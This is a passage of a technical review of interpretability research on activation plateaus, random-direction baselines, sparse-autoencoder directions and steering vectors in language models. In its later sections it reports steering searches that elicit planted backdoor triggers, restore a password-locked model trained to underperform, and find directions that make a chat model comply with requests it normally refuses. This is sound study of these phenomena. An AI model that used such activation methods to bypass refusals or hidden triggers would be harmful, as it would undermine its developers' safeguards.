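If thresholds protect a model's features, plateaus should end sooner along feature directions than along random ones. Three sets of experiments between March and July 2024 seemed to support this. But there are several ways to choose a random direction, and much of the apparent effect disappeared when researchers chose random directions that vary the way real activations do.

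### Isotropic random directions

The simplest random direction is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point anywhere in the space. In March 2024, Wes Gurnee used isotropic directions to measure how much SAEs distort a model's computation. Gurnee replaced GPT-2 small's activations with their SAE reconstructions and, as a control, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions caused a KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as large as the random points did, depending on the layer. If SAE errors were plain noise, the two replacements should have had about the same effect. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) describes this result as having puzzled interpretability researchers.

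Gurnee ruled out two simple explanations. SAE reconstructions tend to be shorter than the original activations, but shortening the originals by the same amount had almost no effect. The gap also remained when Gurnee replaced only one token's activation instead of all of them at once, which kept related errors at different tokens from adding up. The KL divergence at that token was still more than twice as large as for the control. Reconstructions varied widely around the average, with many no worse than a typical random point at the same distance and others far worse.

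The choice of random baseline could also explain why SAE errors had larger effects, without involving thresholds or individual features. Gurnee imagined a model whose 1,000-dimensional activations lie mostly in a 500-dimensional subspace, and which mostly ignores the other dimensions. An isotropic change would then have half its squared length in the dimensions the model mostly ignores. Because KL divergence is quadratic for small changes, this would halve the effect. By the same reasoning, ratios of 2.2 to 4.5 could arise in GPT-2 if only about 350 to 170 of its 768 dimensions mattered and the SAE errors lay entirely within them.

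A month later, Jack Lindsey tested individual directions from an SAE on the residual stream after the third layer of a four-layer transformer, and described the results in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). For each direction, Lindsey took cases where it was active, either set its strength to zero (ablation) or doubled it, and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. These changes affected the model more than Lindsey would have expected by chance.

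One control was an isotropic change of the same size. Lindsey called this control arguably weak because SAEs learn to reconstruct real activations, so their directions probably lie in the more important dimensions. Lindsey also tried a stronger control and concluded that the preliminary results generally supported the idea that SAE directions have special influence on the output.

Ablating a feature had a much larger effect than doubling it, even though the two changes are equal in length and opposite in direction. Thresholds could explain this, since an active feature is already above its threshold and strengthening it further may change little. But loss also depends on whether a change helps or hurts prediction. If a feature helps the model predict the next word, weakening it will tend to raise the loss, and strengthening it may even lower it. The experiment also left only one layer after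 the change, so it could not have detected error correction that builds up over many layers.

### Directions towards other real activations

In July 2024, Heimersheim and Mendel tried to avoid relying on SAEs. Using the same GPT-2 set-up as in their plateau experiment, they moved real activations either towards other real activations from unrelated texts or towards synthetic ones with the right mean and covariance. The KL divergence rose sooner towards real activations, whether they moved in straight lines or by rotation. Isotropic directions had so much less effect than moving towards either kind of target that Heimersheim and Mendel rejected them as a baseline.

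The perturbation size at which the KL divergence reached 0.5 separated real targets from synthetic ones reasonably well, but less clearly than the individual curves seemed to. The difference disappeared when the researchers perturbed the 12th layer instead of the second, so it must arise in the layers between them and not in the final conversion of activations into probabilities.

Heimersheim and Mendel also looked for the local peak of sensitivity that they had conjectured. They blended a direction towards a real activation with two random directions and measured the angle at which each blend left the plateau. The unblended real direction appeared to be the most sensitive. However, if the real direction is more sensitive than the random ones, almost any response would give this result, including a quadratic one without thresholds. Two random directions are also a tiny sample of a 768-dimensional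 space. Heimersheim and Mendel expected that other blends would not show a peak if the real direction contained many features.

### Five kinds of direction

Lee and Heimersheim found a flaw in this test. Both directions subtract the starting activation, which can have a large effect of its own. They therefore added two baselines that do not contain the starting activation and compared five kinds of direction in all.

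| Kind of direction | Formula, before scaling to length 1 |
|---|---|
| Isotropic random | $\mathbf{g}$, drawn from $N(0, I)$ |
| Covariance-matched difference | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{cov}} - \mathbf{x}$ |
| Real difference | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{real}} - \mathbf{x}$ |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{cov},1} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{cov},2}$ |
| Real mixture | $\mathbf{x}_{\text{real},1} - \mathbf{x}_{\text{real},2}$ |

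Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the starting activation, $\mathbf{x}_{\text{real}}$ is an activation from another text, and $\mathbf{x}_{\text{cov}}$ is a synthetic activation with the mean and covariance of real ones. Heimersheim and Mendel had compared the two kinds of difference. A "mixture" in this table is the difference between two activations unrelated to the starting one. It differs from the mixtures of two feature directions used to measure the exponent $p$.

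If activations are sums of features, subtracting one from another removes the bias and leaves

$$\mathbf{x}_1 - \mathbf{x}_2 \approx \sum_i \left[f_i(\mathbf{x}_1) - f_i(\mathbf{x}_2)\right]\mathbf{d}_i$$

A real mixture is therefore a combination of feature directions, though Lee and Heimersheim expected the features with a negative sign to be less meaningful to the model.

### What subtracting the starting activation does

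Suppose an experimenter moves an activation $\mathbf{x}$ by a length $\alpha$ towards a target $\mathbf{x}_t$ at distance $D$. The result is

$$\mathbf{x}' = \left(1 - \frac{\alpha}{D}\right)\mathbf{x} + \frac{\alpha}{D}\,\mathbf{x}_t$$

Moving an activation toward a target activation reduces the weight of the original. At the point in GPT-2 that Lee and Heimersheim studied, two real activations are 81.59 apart on average. At that distance, a move of 41 leaves half of the original, and a move of 82 leaves none. Their longest perturbation, 101, goes past the target and gives the original a weight of −24%. A mixture of the same length adds to the original activation without reducing its weight.

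Perturbing along a difference direction thus weakens all active features at once, much like partially ablating them. Lee and Heimersheim thought this was probably connected to Lindsey's finding that ablating a feature has a larger effect than doubling it.

This is compatible with Gurnee's finding that shortening an activation has almost no effect, because Gurnee shortened activations only slightly and added nothing to them. GPT-2 rescales each layer's input, so half of the original plus half of the target has the same effect on a layer as all of the original plus all of the target. Removing some of the original therefore makes the added target a larger share of the rescaled input.

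### Results with the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim perturbed GPT-2 small's residual stream at the input of layer 6, halfway through the model. They used about 2 million tokens of web text in 16,000 sequences and perturbed every token's activation by lengths from 0 to 101. Their main measure was the KL divergence, averaged over all tokens. They repeated the comparison of baselines on 15 million tokens and got the same result.

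Difference directions had more effect than mixtures, whether the activations were real or synthetic. This was also true at layer 2, although the gap in L2 distance at the end of the model was much smaller there. Covariance-matched mixtures had considerably more effect than isotropic directions.

The comparison of real and synthetic activations tested Heimersheim and Mendel's result most directly. Real differences again had more effect than covariance-matched differences. But real mixtures, which did not include the starting activation, had almost the same effect as covariance-matched mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting the starting activation had probably influenced the earlier result.

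Both of the original directions subtracted the starting activation, so the subtraction alone can't explain why they differed, but their targets may. A path towards another real activation ends where GPT-2 makes predictions that suit a different text. A path towards a synthetic activation ends at a point that may not correspond to any text, so the predictions there may be less definite. A mixture leads to neither point. The earlier difference could come from approaching another activation's stable region rather than from concentrating the perturbation on a few features.

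The near tie between the two mixtures is only weak evidence against thresholds. Because both have the same mean and covariance, a quadratic response would give them nearly the same average effect. With thresholds, real mixtures should have an advantage because they contain fewer features. But the earlier estimate for 200 equally strong features put this advantage at about a tenth in plateau length, which could easily disappear in an average over many tokens.

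In a note later added to the original post, Heimersheim expressed less confidence in the direction result and suggested that the choice of baseline might explain most of it. The plateau result does not depend on comparing directions, because it compares real and synthetic starting points.

### SAE directions against the new baselines

For a more direct test, Lee and Heimersheim perturbed activations along single SAE directions, chosen at random from those active somewhere in the data but not in the current sequence. They also compared traditional SAEs with two newer types. End-to-end SAEs learn to preserve the model's output probabilities, and a variant also learns to preserve the activations of later layers. Because end-to-end training favors directions that affect the output, one might expect these directions to be closer to the features the model uses.

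All SAE directions had more effect than isotropic random directions. Only some SAEs had directions with more effect than covariance-matched mixtures, depending on the type of SAE and its L0. Within each type, SAEs with a lower L0 had directions with larger effects.

Perturbing along end-to-end SAE directions did not affect the model's output more than perturbing along traditional SAE directions. Among SAEs with an L0 of about 30, directions from the plain end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect. Directions from the other end-to-end variant also had less effect than traditional ones when perturbations were short, but this gap narrowed as the perturbations became longer. Lee and Heimersheim suggested that end-to-end directions are closer to isotropic. They also cautioned that comparing SAEs at the same L0 may be unfair, since end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

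These results do not fit the simple threshold account well. If a real mixture divides its length among 200 equally strong features, a push along one inactive feature should end the plateau at about a sixth of the length the mixture needs. Interference already present in the activation would reduce this advantage, but single features should still need clearly shorter pushes. Moderate errors in the SAE directions would not remove such a large difference, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its feature needs to be only 25% longer to have the same projection onto that feature.

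Some of the assumptions behind this estimate may be wrong. If a few strong features dominate each activation, a mixture already concentrates its length on them, and single directions have less of an advantage. Average KL divergence is also a poor measure of where a plateau ends. A push along a single direction might switch on a feature early but hardly change the output, because the feature is irrelevant to the next word. A mixture changes many features, so it is more likely to include a relevant one. An average of 0.5 could also mean that every token has a divergence of 0.5, or that one in ten has a divergence of 5 and the rest have none. Lee and Heimersheim acknowledged that the average might hide important differences in the shapes of the curves. When they looked at individual curves, even the advantage of mixtures over isotropic directions was less clear-cut.

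The trend with L0 has at least two possible explanations. Directions from sparser SAEs may be closer to the model's features. They may also be better aligned with the top principal components, the axes along which activations vary most, as the forum version of the paper suggests. This is plausible because an SAE that can use only a few directions per activation has to cover the largest variations first. Such alignment would make the directions more effective even if they were no closer to the model's features.

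### What covariance matching controls for

The choice between isotropic and covariance-matched directions is a choice of what to count as a feature effect. Suppose that features vary independently and feature $i$ has variance $\sigma_i^2$. A covariance-matched mixture then behaves like the random sum

$$\mathbf{v} = \sum_i \sigma_i\, g_i\, \mathbf{d}_i$$

where each $g_i$ is an independent standard normal number. It contains every feature at once, and the features that vary most get the most weight.

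If the response is quadratic, with matrix $A$, the average response per unit of squared length is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}^T A\,\mathbf{v}]}{\mathbb{E}[\|\mathbf{v}\|^2]} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2\,(\mathbf{d}_i^T A\,\mathbf{d}_i)}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}$$

The right-hand side is the average response along the individual features, weighted by their variance. So if the response is quadratic, perturbing a single feature should shift the output more than the covariance-matched baseline only if the response along that feature is larger than this average.

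Lee and Heimersheim gave every eligible SAE direction an equal chance of selection, so rare and weak ones counted as much as common and strong ones. Suppose there are two perpendicular features, one with a variance of 9 and a response of 4, and the other with a variance of 1 and a response of 1. The covariance-matched average is 3.7, but the equal-weight average is only 2.5. Even in a model without thresholds, randomly chosen feature directions could therefore have a smaller average response than the baseline. To avoid this, an experimenter could choose directions with probability proportional to their variance, or compare each one with random directions along which activations vary by the same amount.

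By the same argument, SAE directions can shift outputs more than isotropic ones even without error correction. Isotropic directions spread evenly over all dimensions, including those in which activations hardly vary, while SAE directions lie more in the dimensions in which activations vary most. If later layers respond more strongly to changes in those dimensions, SAE directions will have larger effects even if they aren't the model's features.

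However, covariance matching can also remove part of a real feature effect, because the dimensions with the most variance may have it due to important features lying there. If feature directions shift the output no more than covariance-matched random ones, the model may still be using the features. The result would show only that individual feature directions have no effect beyond what their dimensions would explain.

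### Other things to hold constant

A fair comparison must also use the same perturbation size and the same token positions. Lee and Heimersheim perturbed the activations at every token, so the effect on one token's prediction included changes passed on from earlier tokens through attention. Theories about a single activation are easier to test by perturbing one token at a time, as Heimersheim and Mendel did.

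The directions being compared should also have equal components along the starting activation, with the same sign. Strengthening a feature, weakening it and switching on an inactive one are different tests, so an experimenter could report the two signs separately for features. Random directions have no natural sign, so the experimenter could average their results over both.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later followed parts of this advice in their tests on larger models. They built 40 random directions from differences between activations, so the directions have the covariance of real activations.

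*Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026) describes a different control for experiments that use SAE directions to suppress personal information in a model's output. For each selected direction, the researchers drew 20 other active directions from the same SAE. They kept the token positions and the size of the change at each token the same and replaced only the direction:

$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha\, m_t\,\hat{\mathbf{d}}_g$$

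Here $\mathbf{h}_t$ is the activation of token $t$, $m_t$ is the size of the selected feature's contribution at that token, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_g$ is the unit vector of another SAE direction.

The researchers added this control because they worried that isotropic changes might disrupt the model more than SAE directions do, by pushing activations away from the region where real ones lie. In GPT-2, however, isotropic changes were less disruptive. An isotropic baseline could therefore overstate or understate the relative effect of SAE directions, and researchers cannot safely treat it as conservative. The control only tests whether one SAE direction differs from others, not whether SAE directions as a group differ from directions that are not features.

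### What remains of the reconstruction puzzle

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's experiment with the new baselines. They confirmed that SAE reconstructions had a much larger effect than isotropic changes of the same length. The effect of mixture directions was generally closer to that of the reconstructions. At layer 6, the reconstructions and the covariance-matched mixtures had nearly the same effect for SAEs with a wide range of L0 values. At other layers, the reconstructions sometimes had a larger effect than the mixtures and sometimes a smaller one, and they did not explain this variation.

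They then extended the errors beyond their natural length by continuing along the line from each activation through its reconstruction. For traditional SAEs, the KL divergence followed a curve similar to that for covariance-matched mixtures. For end-to-end SAEs, it stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. This long flat stretch should not count as evidence of error correction in GPT-2, because end-to-end training rewards reconstructions that barely change the output, even if they are far from the original activation.

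Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) wrote in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that Gurnee's effect "disappears" with the better baseline. This is somewhat stronger than Lee and Heimersheim's results, which differed between layers. Engels and colleagues studied SAE errors in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. Using about 247,000 activations, they tested how well a linear function of the activation could predict the SAE's error. The function explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. Another linear function explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length.

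SAE errors are therefore far from isotropic noise. If part of an error is a linear function of the activation, the error will vary in some of the same ways activations do. This helps explain why covariance-matched directions approximate SAE errors better than isotropic ones do.

The match is still imperfect, because the predictable part of the error also overlapped with the activation, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. If this part makes up half of the error's squared length and the rest is unrelated to the activation, the whole error has a similarity of about 0.35 with the activation, and the component along the activation accounts for about an eighth of the error's squared length. Mixtures lack this component, which Gurnee's shortening test suggests has little effect by itself in GPT-2. If GPT-2's SAE errors have a similar makeup, mixtures of equal length therefore put slightly more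 of their length into changes that affect the output.

Engels and colleagues added either the linearly predictable part or the remainder back to the reconstruction. Each recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to its size, so neither seemed unusually harmful. But a new SAE trained on the remainder left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for one trained on the predictable part, and its directions were harder to interpret. The researchers concluded that the remainder probably contains fewer features missed by the original SAE than the predictable part does. In the middle layers they studied, the remainder also stayed about the same size when SAEs were made wider at constant L0, so wider SAEs may not remove it.

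SAE errors can still be harmful, even when judged against a more realistic baseline. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites a case in which using reconstructions reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the computing power. But Giglemiani and colleagues found that reconstructions in GPT-2 behave mostly like real activations. When they moved an activation towards a reconstruction instead of the corresponding real activation, the steepest rise in the response shifted slightly. They took this shift as a sign that some information had been lost.

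An SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately may also be little better at identifying the directions that matter in the model's computation, so it is not necessarily a better source of directions for a sensitivity test. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compares six SAEs at one point in Gemma-3 1B, on three tasks with 1,800 measurements each. Reconstruction error had almost no correlation (between −0.11 and 0.03) with two measures of how badly the effects of individual SAE directions predicted their combined effect.

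## Evidence from concept directions and from searching for sensitive directions

If SAE directions are poor approximations of a model's features, perturbing along them reveals little about how sensitive the model is to the features themselves. Some researchers have therefore started from a concept, such as gender, and measured the model's response to perturbations along that concept's contrastive direction. Others have searched for the directions that change later layers the most and then checked whether those directions are interpretable.

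### Sensitivity along concept directions

Preliminary results for three concepts appeared in March 2026, three months before Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim published their larger study. The concepts were English to Mandarin, Python to Haskell, and male to female. For each one, the researchers wrote thirty prompts per class that differed only in the concept, such as "The sun rises in the" in English and in Mandarin. They then rotated the last token's activation in ten held-out prompts from the first class along the contrastive direction, towards the second class.

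They tested all three concepts in Gemma 2-9B, but only English to Mandarin in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They perturbed layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen, the earliest layers for which they had SAEs. They then measured the L2 distance at the second-to-last layer. Their random directions were differences between the activations of unrelated web texts, so the baseline reflected how real activations vary.

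In all five combinations of model and concept, the contrastive direction broke the plateau at a much smaller angle than the random differences. SAE directions mostly behaved like random ones.

This gap is much clearer than anything in the GPT-2 experiments, and thresholds could explain it. If the difference between the activations for two unrelated texts is spread over 200 equally strong features, each feature's share is only 0.07 of the difference's length. Between matched prompts, most features cancel. If only "Mandarin" and "English" remained, equally strong and with opposite signs, each one's share would be 0.71 of the length. A quadratic response without thresholds could also produce the gap if later layers happen to respond strongly to language and gender.

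The main SAE test used the ten directions most active on each prompt. A threshold account predicts that these directions will have little effect, because strengthening a feature already above its threshold changes nothing. But SAE directions chosen at random and ones active on the opposite class gave similar results, so choosing the most active directions does not explain the weak effect.

The gap in the English–Mandarin result in Gemma remained under each of several changes to the method: adding the vector instead of rotating, measuring KL divergence or cosine distance instead of L2 distance, and perturbing layer 8 instead of layer 2. The plateaus were weaker at layer 8, as expected with fewer layers left to flatten the response.

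Even with these checks, the language direction may represent "this token is a Chinese character" as much as "this text is in Mandarin". An English prompt and its Mandarin translation end in different tokens, and an activation at layer 2 probably still reflects mainly the token at its position. Gender prompts can avoid this problem by ending in the same word.

When a reader asked whether the perturbed models started to write Chinese, one of the researchers replied that the share of Mandarin tokens in Qwen's output peaked at about 80%, at an angle of about 20 degrees. The internal response peaked at about the same angle, and the text began to change at about the angle where the internal response first rose above zero. In this case, the end of the plateau coincides with a meaningful change in behaviour, not just disruption.

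The researcher added that steering (changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations) depends somewhat on the prompt and the concept. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) makes the more general point that the effect of a steering vector can vary a lot between concepts, prompt templates and layers. Failure to steer a model along a direction is therefore weak evidence that the direction is not a feature.

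### Pushing a prompt away from its own class

The March experiment has a possible confound. Let $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$ be the average activations of the two classes, and let the starting activation be $\mathbf{x} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_A + \mathbf{e}$, where $\mathbf{e}$ is whatever is particular to this prompt. The contrastive direction is then

$$\mathbf{d} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_B - \boldsymbol{\mu}_A = \boldsymbol{\mu}_B + \mathbf{e} - \mathbf{x}$$

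This direction contains the starting activation with a negative sign, and Lee and Heimersheim found in GPT-2 that this alone makes a direction more effective. The random differences came from unrelated texts and did not contain the starting activation.

Rotation at constant length removes this part completely, because it uses only the component of $\mathbf{d}$ perpendicular to $\mathbf{x}$. This part can still affect the check with added vectors.

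Even with rotation, the direction can still weaken the features that define the starting class. Suppose an activation consists of ten perpendicular features at strength 1, one of which is "English", and "Mandarin" is perpendicular to all of them. A 20-degree rotation then has the following results.

| Rotation towards | English | Mandarin | Each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin minus English | 0.23 | 0.78 | 1.02 |
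| Mandarin alone | 0.94 | 1.08 | 0.94 |
| An unrelated direction | 0.94 | 0 | 0.94 |

The contrastive rotation removes most of "English" and leaves the other nine features almost untouched. The model's strong response could come from losing the old language, gaining the new one, or both. Each would be a real effect of features, but the threshold argument for sensitive directions is about switching on inactive features. Losing "English" might also help explain why SAE directions that are active on Mandarin text had so little effect, since adding them does not remove "English".

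The June study avoids most of this problem by starting from general web text instead of prompts from one of the two classes. For most of the 30 starting texts, directions for wealth and gender in Gemma still had more effect than random ones at every angle. But that comparison used isotropic random directions. A stricter test would combine general web text with the March study's stronger baseline.

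### Searching for the directions with the largest effect

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, worked without any concept. They added a vector to the residual stream at an early layer and used gradient ascent to find the vector that changed a later layer the most. In its simplest form, the search solves

$$\max_{\|\mathbf{v}\| = 1}\ \|\Delta(R\,\mathbf{v})\|^2$$

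Here $\Delta(R\,\mathbf{v})$ is the change in the later layer's activations from adding $R\,\mathbf{v}$, and $R$ is a fixed length. The full version has extra settings that can favour large changes at a few tokens over small changes at many. The search can run on a single prompt. Different random starting points lead to different solutions, and the researchers often also required each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones.

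This objective doesn't reward meaningful changes, yet for most prompts they tried, Mack and Turner found an intermediate "Goldilocks" length $R$ at which the model still wrote fluently but about something else. The output could plausibly have gone straight from unchanged to gibberish as $R$ increased.

One vector in Qwen-14B-Chat made the model treat questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to tame a cat, it said the player should feed the cat raw fish. Another vector made the model answer as if the user were playing Dungeons and Dragons, so it responded to a question about mining diamonds by explaining the dice roll required. The search had used a single prompt that mentioned neither game. In the much smaller Qwen-1.8B-Base, a vector found with one arithmetic prompt made the model reason step by step, which raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

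The search selected these vectors for their large downstream effects, so they can't show that features are sensitive. They can help test the converse, that sensitive directions are features, but the success rate is modest. Most of the 32 vectors in the Qwen-14B-Chat experiment only led the model to rephrase its usual answer, and the write-up concentrates on four.

Mack and Turner also tested the search on behaviours they had planted in a model. They trained two versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that certain inputs triggered planted replies. If the first sum in the problem was 0 + 0, for example, the model said it loved cheese. After tuning the settings by hand, they searched for 100 vectors on a prompt without any trigger. Two vectors in one version and one in the other produced the cheese reply, and a few more produced the second planted reply. The search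 can therefore find behaviours known to exist in the model, but nearly all the other vectors gave noisy versions of the normal reasoning.

Mack and Turner also had the impression that random vectors have no Goldilocks length. At the lengths that worked for the learned vectors, random vectors typically changed nothing or only rephrased the answer. Mack and Turner took this difference as a sign that the learned vectors lie along directions that matter to the model's computation. They did not measure the difference systematically, and using isotropic random vectors would make it look larger than it is.

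A reader commenting on Mack and Turner's post objected that such vectors may push activations to places where no text would take them. The vectors would then show what a network can be made to do, not how it normally works. The Minecraft vector gives this objection some support, because it made the model talk about Minecraft but disturbed some of what the model knew about the game. The steered model wrongly recommended fish for taming a wolf, while the unsteered model correctly answered "bones" when asked about wolves in Minecraft.

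Another reader suggested that the right length is probably just enough to leave the activation plateau. A small replication on Llama 3.2-1B is compatible with this, though it did not measure the plateau. The model's answers were most varied at a certain length and became repetitive beyond it, and lengths near that peak worked fairly well for finding meaningful vectors.

Similar searches also return a mix of meaningful and meaningless results. *Unsupervised Discovery of Steering Vectors* describes 20 small sets of weight changes trained to make Qwen1.5-14B behave in new ways. Only five corresponded to a single interpretable direction.

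### How much of the effect is linear

Mack and Turner's second method, which they introduced in *Deep Causal Transcoding* (2024), replaces the stretch of the network between the two layers with a simple approximation:

$$\Delta(R\,\mathbf{v}) \approx \sum_{l} \alpha_l\,\sigma(\mathbf{v}_l \cdot \mathbf{v})\,\mathbf{u}_l$$

Each term projects the perturbation onto an input direction $\mathbf{v}_l$, applies a function $\sigma$, and outputs the result along a direction $\mathbf{u}_l$, scaled by $\alpha_l$. The input directions are used as steering vectors. This resembles the model in which thresholds are applied to values read off along particular directions.

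The choice of $\sigma$ determines what the method can find:

- **Linear:** the input directions are the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the matrix $J$ of derivatives between the two layers. There are at most as many as the space has dimensions, all perpendicular to each other.
- **Quadratic:** the method uses second derivatives. In principle, these can identify overlapping directions, even more of them than there are dimensions.
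- **Exponential:** the method uses derivatives of every order, and its objective is approximately that of the original search.

Mack and Turner compared how strongly the best direction of each kind moved Qwen1.5-7B-Chat from refusing to agreeing on new prompts. The exponential version did best and the linear one worst, which suggests that the nonlinear part of the response helps identify which directions matter. They fitted only 512 directions in a 4,096-dimensional space, so the result is not evidence of superposition.

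As in the earlier work, some directions had a recognisable meaning. One made a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model explain unrelated words as music theory terms. Another partly restored the abilities of a mathematics model that other researchers had trained to perform badly unless the prompt contained a password. The model's accuracy without the password rose from 3% to 23%, compared with 65% with it.

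The method chooses the length $R$ by drawing random directions and increasing $R$ until the response departs from the linear prediction by a set amount. If thresholds protect features, this $R$ should be too large, because random perturbations must be longer than perturbations along feature directions to cross a threshold. But in one retrained version of Mistral-7B it was too small, and Mack and Turner had to multiply it by four to get any meaningful effect.

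Later work is more favorable to the linear version. For very small perturbations, the squared response is a quadratic form that grows fastest along the top singular vectors of $J$. *Power Steering* (2026) describes a way to compute these vectors with only about 15 forward passes per pair of layers. In a search over 378 pairs of layers in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best vector raised accuracy on simple arithmetic in an unusual format from 6% to 90% by inducing step-by-step reasoning. The model could already multiply, so the vector probably helped more with the format than with the arithmetic. The same vector lowered accuracy on hard word problems from 79% to 68%.

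In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand tested these vectors in Qwen3-14B on seven sets of questions about risky behaviour. The vectors performed almost as well as those from Mack and Turner's original search, and both kinds steered the model more strongly than contrastive vectors did. In the earlier comparison in *Power Steering*, however, each search produced 12 vectors, and the best one was chosen partly by its effect on the evaluation questions, while there was only one contrastive vector. The contrastive vector also never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, whereas the others often did at large sizes.

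*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) provides further evidence for the linear view. It uses averaged derivatives to compute a direction for each of 300 words. In 18 of 19 models, adding a word's direction about halfway through the model made that word the top prediction among 1,500 candidates in 92% to 100% of cases. The derivatives also predicted the effects on other words fairly well, with an average rank correlation of 0.70 between predicted and measured changes.

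If derivatives at the original activation can identify many effective steering directions, thresholds aren't necessary to explain why those directions work. But Mack reported trying the leading directions of essentially the same quadratic form on one prompt in Qwen-1.8B and seeing nothing interesting at any vector length. The experiments with word directions also added them halfway through the models, where fewer layers remain to create a plateau than in the experiments at layer 2.

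Sensitivity to very small changes is also a poor guide to which directions a model uses. *Power Steering* reports that unperturbed activations pointed along the useful arithmetic vector 3.7 times as strongly as along a random direction on arithmetic prompts, and 0.6 times as strongly on word problems without mathematics. This partly answers the objection about unnatural activations. The later layer is even more sensitive to the top singular vector for the same pair of layers, but on the arithmetic prompts activations pointed along that vector only a third as strongly as along a random direction, and it did not help with the task. A large KL divergence did not guarantee a meaningful change either. Sometimes only the formatting changed, or the model produced one nonsensical token and then continued as usual.

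### Eight hundred ways to make a model write code

A researcher whom Turner mentored found a more serious difficulty in 2024. The researcher started with a vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer every question in Python code, then searched for other vectors that produced the same activations eight layers later, each perpendicular to all the previous ones. More than 800 of these vectors made the model write code, in an activation space of 2,048 dimensions.

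If every effective direction were a feature, the model would have over 800 separate features for writing code. The obvious alternative is that each vector contains a little of one true "code" direction, but the amount would have to be small. The squared cosines between one direction and any set of perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1, so if 800 such vectors all have the same cosine with the true direction, that cosine is at most 0.035. The new vectors were up to about 20 long, so adding one would move the activation by at most about 0.7 along the true direction.

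A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.022 with any given direction, so about one in 18 random vectors of length 20 would also move the activation by at least 0.7 towards "code". A reader's measurements suggest that this shift alone is not enough to make the model write code, because the coding vectors led to nearly parallel activations eight layers later and random vectors did not.

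Even so, the vectors seem to have something in common, because their averages also produced code when the researcher scaled them up. The researcher had first reported that the average of 20 vectors did not produce code. But the average of 20 perpendicular vectors of length 20 is only about 4.5 long, and individual vectors stopped working even at length 7.

The researcher considered several explanations and found none fully convincing. One was that the model might store common concepts redundantly, so that it can use whichever copy interferes least with everything else it is representing. If so, rarer concepts should have fewer vectors. However, the researcher later counted roughly 800 vectors each for two other behaviours, writing as an alien species and posing science problems. Finding similar numbers for such different behaviours suggests that the count depends more on the search and the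 size of the space than on the concept.

The vectors might also be artificial perturbations that no text would produce. Their length supports this, since the original vector worked at length 7 and the others did not work at that length. But the search did not penalize length, so shorter ones may exist. The researcher proposed checking whether these directions are present when the model writes code normally, which would help settle this.

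*Deep Causal Transcoding* reports a similar case in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, where adding any one of 240 directions made the model agree to requests it normally refuses. The directions overlapped, with an average absolute cosine of 0.36, but adding their average worked less well than adding the best individual one, so they were not just noisy copies of one direction. When Mack and Turner removed directions instead, the average worked better than any individual direction. They suggested that the model normally relies on one primary direction, but that many secondary ones can trigger the same behaviour when added. An experiment that only adds directions would not distinguish the primary direction from the secondary ones.

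The null space of the Jacobian, the set of directions that have no effect on the output to first order, gives another reason to doubt that an effective vector is unique. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) point out that adding such a direction to a steering vector doesn't change what it does. For five traits, such as formality and politeness, in two models, adding a random perpendicular vector of length 1 made little difference to the generated text.

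Plateaus would also produce this result, because a short random push should have almost no effect. So the experiment can't distinguish directions that never affect the output from directions that affect it only when the push is large enough. Venkatesh and Kurapath also report that two largely opposite sentiment vectors (a cosine of −0.54) had statistically equivalent effects. They see this as evidence that very different vectors can have the same effect, but it could also mean that neither vector did much or that the test was too weak to detect a difference.

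Adding a component that the model ignores makes a vector longer but no more effective. The original "code" vector worked at about a third of the length of the others, so the shortest vector that produces an effect is a better candidate for a feature than an arbitrary vector that produces the same effect. But the shortest vector could still be a blend of several features. Ruling that out would require knowing whether the model responds more readily to the direction itself than to mixtures of it with other directions.

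## Evidence from mixing two directions

Heimersheim and Mendel conjectured that features are local peaks of sensitivity. This is hard to test by tilting a push slightly away from a feature direction, because the expected difference is small. With an exponent $p$ of 2.3, a push along 0.99 times a feature direction plus a little of another needs to be only about 0.5% longer than one along the feature itself to have the same effect. In June 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore measured the whole range of mixtures between two directions. They describe the results as the first empirical evidence that language models have feature-specific error correction, which leaves a model more responsive along its feature directions than along others.

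### Measuring one pair

Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-9B. The starting points were the last-token activations of 30 five-token pieces of web text, which had no connection to the concepts being tested. For each pair of directions, the procedure was as follows:

1. Remove the part of each direction that lies along the starting activation, then make the two directions perpendicular to each other.
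2. Choose a mixing angle between 0 degrees (the first direction alone) and 90 degrees (the second alone).
3. Rotate each starting activation at layer 2 towards this mixture, by larger and larger angles.
4. Measure how far the activation at the second-to-last layer moves, and take the median over the 30 texts.
5. Find the smallest rotation at which this median passes a threshold.
6. Repeat for other mixing angles, and fit the superellipse that best matches all the points, typically about 33 of them. Its exponent is $p$.

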